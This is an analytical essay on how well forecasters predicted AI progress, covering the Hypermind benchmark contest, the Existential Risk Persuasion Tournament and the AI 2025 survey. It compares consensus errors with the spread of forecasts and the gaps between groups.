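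Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) explains that an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional exams, so guessing scores about 25%. The other two test computer vision, one by having systems recognise actions in short videos and the other by having them classify images altered to fool them.

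When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The benchmark's creators had found that larger models did only slightly better. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, quotes their view that substantial progress would need better algorithms "rather than just scale".

### The first results

Each forecaster set a most likely value, a standard deviation and a skew. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes how Hypermind combines these answers into a pooled forecast. The width of the pooled forecast includes both the disagreement among forecasters and the uncertainty each one stated. The consensus in this table is the central value of the pooled forecast.

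| Benchmark | Date | Consensus | Outcome | Error (points) | Position of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | above the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | inside, towards the upper end |
| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | inside, towards the lower end |
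| MATH | June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 too low | inside the range |
| MMLU | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 too low | far above the range |

The first MATH forecast was by far the worst. By June 2022, the score had almost reached the 52% that forecasters had expected for mid-2025.

We can estimate an upper limit on how much the forecasters disagreed about MATH. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If that means a chance of at most 5%, and the pooled forecast was roughly a bell curve, its standard deviation was at most 4.4 points. By the law of total variance, disagreement can't exceed that standard deviation, so the consensus error was more than eight times the disagreement. For MMLU, the same reasoning puts disagreement at no more than about 6 points, compared with an error of 10.4. The MATH forecast alone shows that a panel can agree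 closely and still be very wrong.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had put in too little effort. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each year's question. Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters, but Steinhardt later wrote that they had not seemed especially good at AI questions. He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its forecasters were better and better paid, but they also expected much slower progress than occurred. The score that models reached on MATH in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

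### What everyone failed to foresee

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives scores for three versions of Minerva with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Parameters | One answer per problem | Most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
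| 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest version, giving only one answer per problem, scored above the consensus forecast of 12.7%. This version was about a twentieth the size of GPT-3, the best-known language model when the contest began, so underestimating how large models would become does not fully explain the forecasters' mistake.

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt lists other changes Google had made. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. It trained the model further on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the mathematical notation that earlier web-text collection had often thrown away. It also had the largest version solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few to get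 it right. Wrong answers therefore tend to differ from each other, unlike the forecasters' errors.

The surprise on MMLU came mainly from changes in training. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% in December 2021, already more than the forecasters expected for June 2022. Three months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% with only 70 billion parameters, because DeepMind had trained it on far more text relative to its size.

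Nobody's forecast allowed enough for these advances, so the forecasters shared most of the error. Eli Lifland, who took part, explains his own mistake in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and he gave too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks usually rise. He still came 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round because the rest of the crowd also missed badly on the same two questions.

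The AI researcher Owain Evans argued afterwards that the forecasts should have been wider. Few people had tried to do well on MATH, so the low score was weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. Evans acknowledged that this was hindsight, but the LAMBADA figures were available in 2021.

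### The limit on the width of a forecast

The forecasts were narrow partly because Hypermind's form capped the standard deviation people could enter. Before any results were in, Lifland complained that the limits were arbitrary, varied between questions, and made his own forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. Another participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), remembered that the cap had "massively constrained some predictions".

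A cap like this reduces stated uncertainty but not disagreement, because forecasters can still choose any central forecast. Suppose everyone wants to enter a standard deviation of 12 points, the form allows at most 6, and the central forecasts have a standard deviation of 4. The pooled standard deviation is then 7.2 points instead of 12.6. Someone who saw only the pooled range would think the forecasters were much surer than they were.

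The cap may explain the first miss on MMLU, but not the miss on MATH. Lifland later gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result if the form had let him widen it. On MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible form. Samotsvety used a different tool, with no limit on width, and was surprised too.

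The form may also have reduced disagreement. The participant who remembered the cap recalled that Hypermind displayed the current best score next to the question, and suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters' estimates down towards it. If so, some of the agreement came from people starting at the same number.

### The second round

After the first results were known, Hypermind accepted new forecasts for June 2023 until mid-August 2022. In 2021 the crowd had expected a score of 21% on the MATH benchmark by June 2023, but by July 2022 its median forecast was 64.1%. The actual score, 69.6%, was within the range of the newer forecast.

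The median forecast had risen by 43 points because everyone now knew about Minerva. The outcome was only 5.5 points above this new median, so a range as narrow as the first one could have contained it. The success therefore doesn't show that the forecasters had learned to give wider ranges.

On MMLU, the crowd's range was again much too narrow, and its error was larger than the year before. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that this median looked too low even if there were no new discoveries. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva was about 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, so a single model with both strengths would have scored about 74%.

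By then Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts, made in an hour-long exercise with his research group. For MATH, his median was 73% and his 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%. The outcome fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. For MMLU, his median was 82% and his 50% interval ran from 77% to 89%. The outcome fell at the 66th percentile. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave similar forecasts, and he judged that they did slightly better than he had. He thought Hypermind had the better forecast on MATH, where its range was narrower than his and still contained the outcome, but its miss on MMLU put it last overall.

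The width of Steinhardt's MATH forecast came largely from comparing several methods. If scores had kept rising at the previous year's rate, they would have reached 85%. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. Adding up the improvements that seemed within reach also gave 71%, but he allowed a 12% chance that no lab would publish a significant advance. One person's range can reflect differences between methods that would not show up in the spread of a panel's forecasts if every panelist used the same method.

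Steinhardt also raised his median from 71% to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%. The two forecasts were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is hard to say whether machine learning researchers would have done better than the crowd in the first round, because Planned Obsolescence found none who had registered forecasts for it. Steinhardt gave no numbers in 2021 either, but he wrote at the time that the crowd expected faster progress than he did, and that its forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 had surprised him. He believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. By his own account, he went from doing worse than the Hypermind crowd to doing better within a year. He thinks effort explains part of the change, since the researchers' earlier views came from casual conversations, and that people who choose to register forecasts may also be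 better forecasters. Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament forecast the same two benchmarks, but for 2024 and 2030.

### How much evidence six results provide

Two of the four outcomes in the first round fell outside the 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the questions unrelated, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, and if they always hit or missed together, both would miss 10% of the time. In the second round, one miss in two outcomes would happen 18% of the time with accurate intervals and unrelated questions. The size of the misses is stronger evidence of overconfidence than their number. Four benchmarks are far too few to test whether errors were larger where forecasters disagreed more.

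The size of the misses also depended on which results the contest counted. The 69.6% on MATH came from an OpenAI paper that also reported a better way of choosing among a model's answers. That method scored about ten points higher but used training data that the contest did not allow. If the rules had allowed it, the outcome would have been about 80%, and the Hypermind crowd's forecast would have been roughly 15 points too low on MATH as well.

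The largest miss depended on a single day. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the first question resolved. If it had published a day later, the best score at resolution would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, even though the forecasters' disagreement would have been the same.

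## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: benchmarks, compute and climate

Unlike the Hypermind contest, which treated its forecasters as a single crowd, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together two groups with different kinds of expertise and paid them to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022. Its results can show whether a gap between groups predicts error better than the spread within one group, and how much disagreement remains after people share their evidence.

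The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, meaning risks that could destroy humanity or its prospects. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages in which people revised their forecasts while trading written arguments in teams. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. On questions with answers decades away, it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

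By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the accuracy report it published that September. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual performance by roughly one standard deviation, so much of the individual error cancelled out. But even the medians did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

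### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Three of the AI questions were about the best score on a benchmark: MATH and MMLU, which the Hypermind crowd had also forecast, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. A fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes.

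| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, they show whether the forecasters' intervals contained the outcomes. An 80% interval normally leaves out the top and bottom tenths of a forecast, so it contains any outcome with a probability above 10% in this table. The superforecasters' 80% intervals contained only one of the four outcomes, and the experts' contained three. The 90% intervals contained three for the superforecasters and all four for the experts.

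If the four outcomes were unrelated and the superforecasters' probabilities were accurate, surprises this large would occur less than 1% of the time. For the experts, the figure is 13%. But all four outcomes depend on progress in similar AI systems. If a single surprise caused all four, the evidence is little more than one event that the superforecasters thought had about a one in ten chance, which is a much milder failure than the first Hypermind forecast for MATH.

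The experts did better than the superforecasters. Their ranges for 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU were also narrower, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*. On MATH, the experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. A 21.4% chance would fit a score in the high 80s, which would put their median less than ten points too low. The superforecasters gave wider ranges but were further off, mainly because their central forecasts were too low.

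The MATH question also shows a disagreement that came from missing information. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva had already scored 50.3% in mid-2022. Steinhardt suggests that some superforecasters had run out of time, and that the experts may have heard of Minerva sooner. At least one forecaster later cited Hypermind's miss in the discussion as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters then raised their forecasts considerably, so sharing information both reduced the disagreement and made the forecasts more accurate.

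In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant says they withdrew from the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Their information therefore never reached the discussion, and the most useful forecast on that question was missing from both the consensus and the spread.

### The cost of the largest training run

Participants also forecast how much the most expensive AI experiment would spend on computing by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the median was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts of all kinds. (Only five or six AI specialists answered the compute questions, too few to analyse separately.)

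For 2023, the research organisation Epoch estimated that the largest training run cost about $60 million. Since a record cannot fall, the superforecasters' median was already too low by a factor of 1.7 with a year left. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which prices computing at cloud rental rates, gives higher estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so by Stanford's figures both groups' forecasts for the end of 2024 were too low before the tournament had closed.

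Few people outside OpenAI could have known that. One team reasoned that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", because developers would run short of text to train on. Teams also argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and that technology companies were cutting their budgets. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the question also covered unreleased models, but that the forecasters did not mention that the most expensive run might be secret.

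The forecasts for 2030 look even worse. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, report that both groups expected the largest training run that year to cost around $100 million to $180 million. Stanford's estimate of the cost of training Gemini Ultra in 2023 already exceeds that range.

The forecasters' arguments show why their forecasts differed. People with low forecasts multiplied current costs by a modest factor. People with high forecasts started from what a large company or a national megaproject could afford, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards it. The second approach came closer. In a team with both kinds of forecaster, the spread reflected two models of how AI companies behave, and the median was much nearer to the low forecasters' model, which failed.

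In a comment on Cotra and Piper's article, Lukas Finnveden points out that the experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs by more than the superforecasters raised theirs, so the gap between the groups shrank while their average moved further from the truth. Anyone who took the smaller gap as a sign of lower uncertainty would have become more confident as the average forecast got worse.

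Some forecasters answering a question about the price of computing started from outdated figures, so they unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Part of that gap may come from differing definitions, since the tournament asked about a chip's retail price at launch.

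The two groups also made similar forecasts for the growth of training budgets, and both were far below the trend. Hadshar infers yearly growth of 6.4 to 11% from the superforecasters' 90% ranges for 2024 and 2050, and 5.7 to 19.5% from the experts'. Epoch's 80% range, based on past trends, is 34 to 91%. Hadshar warns that the three ranges are not strictly comparable. Growth of 34% a year could also hardly last until 2050. Still, someone who saw only the tournament's forecasts would have found two groups with different backgrounds agreeing on slow growth.

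### Climate technology and the gap between groups

Superforecasters and climate experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the climate experts' was 0.60 million.

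These forecasts and the training costs are in different units, so the next table uses ratios. The gap is the larger group median divided by the smaller. The midpoint is the geometric mean of the two medians, and the miss is the factor by which the midpoint was wrong. The last column is the logarithm of the miss divided by the logarithm of the gap. For training cost, I use Stanford's $191 million as a minimum.

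| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome | Gap | Miss of the midpoint | Miss relative to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Largest training run by 2024 | $35 million | $60 million | at least $191 million | 1.7 | at least 4.2 | at least 2.6 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt | 1.9 | 44 | 6.0 |

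The groups disagreed more where the midpoint was further off. But with only three questions, the rankings by disagreement and by error would match by chance one time in six. The match also depends on the estimate of training costs. With Epoch's $60 million, the midpoint for training costs would be off by a factor of only 1.3, less than the hydrogen forecast, where the groups disagreed least.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts clearly understated the size of the errors. If the groups' errors were independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$ on the logarithmic scale, the variance would be $2\sigma^2$ for the difference between their forecasts and $\sigma^2/2$ for the error of the midpoint. The midpoint's typical error would then be half the gap. In the table it is 2.5 to 6 times the gap, at least five times what independent errors would produce.

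In principle, a gap between groups should be a better warning of error than the spread within one, because it can reveal mistakes shared by people with the same training, though not mistakes that both groups make. On all three questions in the table and all four AI questions above, both groups' central forecasts were on the same side of the outcome. The institute chose most of these examples because they were surprising, so they exaggerate how often this happens, but they still show that recruiting a second kind of forecaster doesn't guarantee an independent check.

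We see no sign in the AI questions that the gap between experts and superforecasters grew with the error. We can compare the questions by converting each probability to a distance from the median, in standard deviations of a bell curve. The outcome was 0.8 standard deviations from the superforecasters' median on QuALITY, their best result of the four, and 2.0 on the Olympiad, their worst. The experts were closer by nearly the same amount on both, 0.7 standard deviations on QuALITY and 0.6 on the Olympiad.

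The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters on all of these questions. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the gap also didn't show which group to trust.

The small size of the expert groups makes it harder to tell whether the spread within groups did any better. With five people whose forecasts follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated one. A comparison across a handful of questions would mostly reflect that noise. The superforecasters gave more than 30 answers to each compute question, so they offer a better measure of spread, but their backgrounds varied little.

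### Four months of argument

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about long-run risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

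Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues (2023) ask in *Forecasting existential risks* why forecasters with a financial incentive to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging millions of words.

Within the groups, the spread did change, falling among superforecasters and rising among AI experts. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' central dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. Another question asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The standard deviation of those forecasts fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts. If spread measured uncertainty about AI, these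 results would mean that the future became more certain for superforecasters and less certain for AI experts over the same four months.

Nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second, so one or two people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is based on about 30 people, but they may have converged without learning anything. In a comment on Cotra and Piper's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspects that superforecasters defer to one another. Deferring is often sensible, since other superforecasters are usually accurate, but it reduces the spread of forecasts without adding evidence.

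Participants gave practical reasons why the groups did not converge. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss complex topics and had wanted calls. If these complaints are right, the disagreement persisted partly because people never properly exchanged their evidence.

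### A follow-up with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

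At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

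The institute selected these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart AI experts usually are. But each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding a less likely cause of lasting disagreement.

The groups were also closer on some long-run questions than in their headline forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within the next thousand years. They differed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

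This came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

### What shared evidence can and cannot remove

People who start from different assumptions can share all their evidence, interpret it in the same way and still disagree. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which a person's new odds on an event equal their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't.

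A 20% chance of catastrophe corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 1, and a 0.12% chance to odds of about 0.0012 to 1, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times as high as the sceptics'. If both groups saw evidence that multiplied their odds by ten, the odds would become 2.5 to 1 and 0.012 to 1, which are probabilities of 71% and 1.2%. The ratio of the odds would still be 208, but the gap between the probabilities would grow from 20 to 70 percentage points. Equally strong evidence against a catastrophe would also leave the ratio unchanged, but would shrink the gap from 20 points to about 2.4.

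So failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Exchanging evidence removes disagreement that arises because one side knows something the other doesn't, as with Minerva's score on MATH. Any disagreement that remains after a thorough exchange must come from something else, such as different starting assumptions, different views about which arguments count as evidence, carelessness, or a wish to defend an earlier position.

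Forecasts of risk were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Independent noise in each answer would not produce that correlation. It suggests that people bring a general view of how dangerous the world is to each question, though some may just give higher numbers than others.

The experts' answers also contained noise. In a survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen by 2100. Anyone answering consistently would give the later date at least as high a probability, so at least some experts must have contradicted themselves, even though they had just spent months on forecasting.

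Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The same pattern would appear if people had different theories about what happens after AI becomes very capable, since they could still agree about the next two years. The smaller study fits this second explanation somewhat better, because its participants knew each other's arguments and said their disagreement was about the long run.

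Disagreement about starting assumptions is still a reason for someone acting on the forecasts to be uncertain, unless they have grounds for preferring one set of assumptions. A track record could provide those grounds, but the resolved questions offer little help. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and so did little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. The more worried group did better on the AI questions, but those covered only a few related outcomes.

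The two sides mostly expected the same short-run results, so those results could do little to settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. In the 22-person study, participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

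## The AI 2025 survey: spread, stated ranges and results on the same questions

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey asked for forecasts only one year ahead and let respondents add an 80% interval to each central forecast. We can therefore check the consensus, the stated ranges and, to some extent, the disagreement against the same outcomes. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, organised the survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

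The organisers recruited respondents mainly through X and a newsletter, so the sample was not a cross-section of AI experts. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results after the year ended, reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a combined date of 2047 for a similar milestone. Three quarters of the AI 2025 respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The spread among people with such similar views may be much smaller than the spread among AI researchers in general.

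### The results

The consensus in this table is the median of the respondents' central forecasts.

| Question | What it measures | Value given to respondents | Consensus | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
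| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

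The consensus forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but off by nearly a factor of two on revenue. It was too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench and public concern, so a single misjudgment of the pace of AI can't explain all the errors.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The organisers first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the consensus forecast. Most of the OSWorld tasks also changed in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have scored higher. The figure for public concern depends on which months of polling are averaged. Ajeya Cotra, a survey participant, writes on Planned Obsolescence that it was 1% in December 2025. By that figure, the consensus would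 be too high by a factor of two instead of three.

On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were training their models for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%. Some problems may have remained too hard, since all the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of them, slightly less than the consensus forecast for a single model. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also forecast too high a score, 85% by mid-2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the actual score as 74.5%.

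The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. For help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30%, and Epoch AI counts this rating as having risen too. Binksmith and colleagues had expected in May 2025 to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. The change voided a fourth question, about persuasion.

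### Errors that came from the questionnaire

The two largest underestimates came partly from outdated figures in the survey. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The consensus implied a gain of 27 points over the year. Adding that gain to 45% would have given 72%, reducing the error from 20 points to 10.

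The revenue question's baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The consensus forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the baseline. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's estimate gives about $22 billion, which removes nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8.

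Epoch AI also considers whether respondents forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest were vague. Cotra misread the question as asking for the full-year total, but thinks the mistake made little difference because the forecast came from multiplying the starting figure by a growth factor.

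Everyone who relied on the outdated figures made the same mistake, which added to the shared error but didn't show up in the spread.

### What the o3 announcement did to the forecasts

In December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it solved around a quarter of the FrontierMath problems. The previous record was 2%. Because the survey stayed open for another month, we can compare forecasts made before and after the announcement.

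Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before OpenAI's o3 announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. The median forecast for a year later therefore rose by about 40 points, from roughly 11% to roughly 51%, while the best score had risen by 22. Epoch AI thinks forecasters slightly overreacted. Part of the overshoot may be because OpenAI tested o3 itself, while the final result comes from Epoch AI's own tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

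The overall consensus was therefore accurate partly by luck. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. The median of 40% falls between the forecasts of the early group, which were much too low, and those of the later group, which were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed before the announcement, the consensus error would have been about 30 points instead of 0.7.

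Binksmith and colleagues show the spread of answers in charts and give no quartiles, but the medians tell us something about how the news affected it. Before o3, half of the forecasts must have been between 2% and about 11%, because a record can't fall. The lower quartile was thus at most nine points below the median. After o3, it was probably at least ten points below. About 206 of the 413 forecasters must have answered 40% or less to produce the overall median, and at most 138 of them can have come from the early group. That leaves at least 68 of the 275 later forecasters, or about a quarter, at 40% or below, while their median was about 51%. (This assumes that both groups were equally likely to answer the FrontierMath question, which 353 people did.)

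So the news seems to have widened the spread in the lower half of the forecasts while cutting the consensus error by about two thirds. When the best score was 2%, almost everyone who expected slow progress gave a similar low number. After it jumped, people could reasonably disagree about whether it would stall or keep rising. But anyone who used the spread as a measure of uncertainty would have trusted the early forecasts more, even though their consensus was less accurate.

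Combining the two groups also adds to the spread. If a third of respondents all answered 11% and the other two thirds all answered 51%, the standard deviation would be about 19 points. Much of the survey's overall spread on FrontierMath may therefore reflect when people answered rather than differences of opinion.

Respondents were not randomly assigned to answer early or late. Those who answered later may have heard of the survey from different people, and they had a few more weeks of other news. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a 40-point shift. Forecasts on the other benchmarks also generally rose after the announcement.

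### Disagreement and error on six questions

The survey's quartiles weren't published, so we can't rank its questions by the spread within the panel. A rougher measure is the difference between the panel's forecasts and those on Metaculus, where the organisers also posted their questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists medians from early 2025, after the o3 announcement, based on 8 to 15 forecasters per question.

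The table puts the six questions on one scale by dividing both the gap between the two medians and the survey's consensus error by the quantity's actual change over the year, measured from the value given to respondents. On Cybench, for example, the medians were 62% and 70.3%, and the score rose by 47 points, so the 8.3-point gap is 18% of the change.

| Question | Metaculus median | Gap between the medians | Rank by gap | Survey's consensus error | Rank by error |
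|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 65.7% | 66% | 1 | 2% | 6 |
| RE-Bench | 1.25 | 28% | 2 | 6% | 5 |
| OSWorld | 70.8% | 22% | 3 | 26% | 4 |
| Cybench | 70.3% | 18% | 4 | 43% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.3% | 5% | 5 | 27% | 3 |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 1% | 6 | 56% | 1 |

The two orders are almost exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Public concern, which is not among the six, would have the largest error on this scale because it hardly changed during the year.

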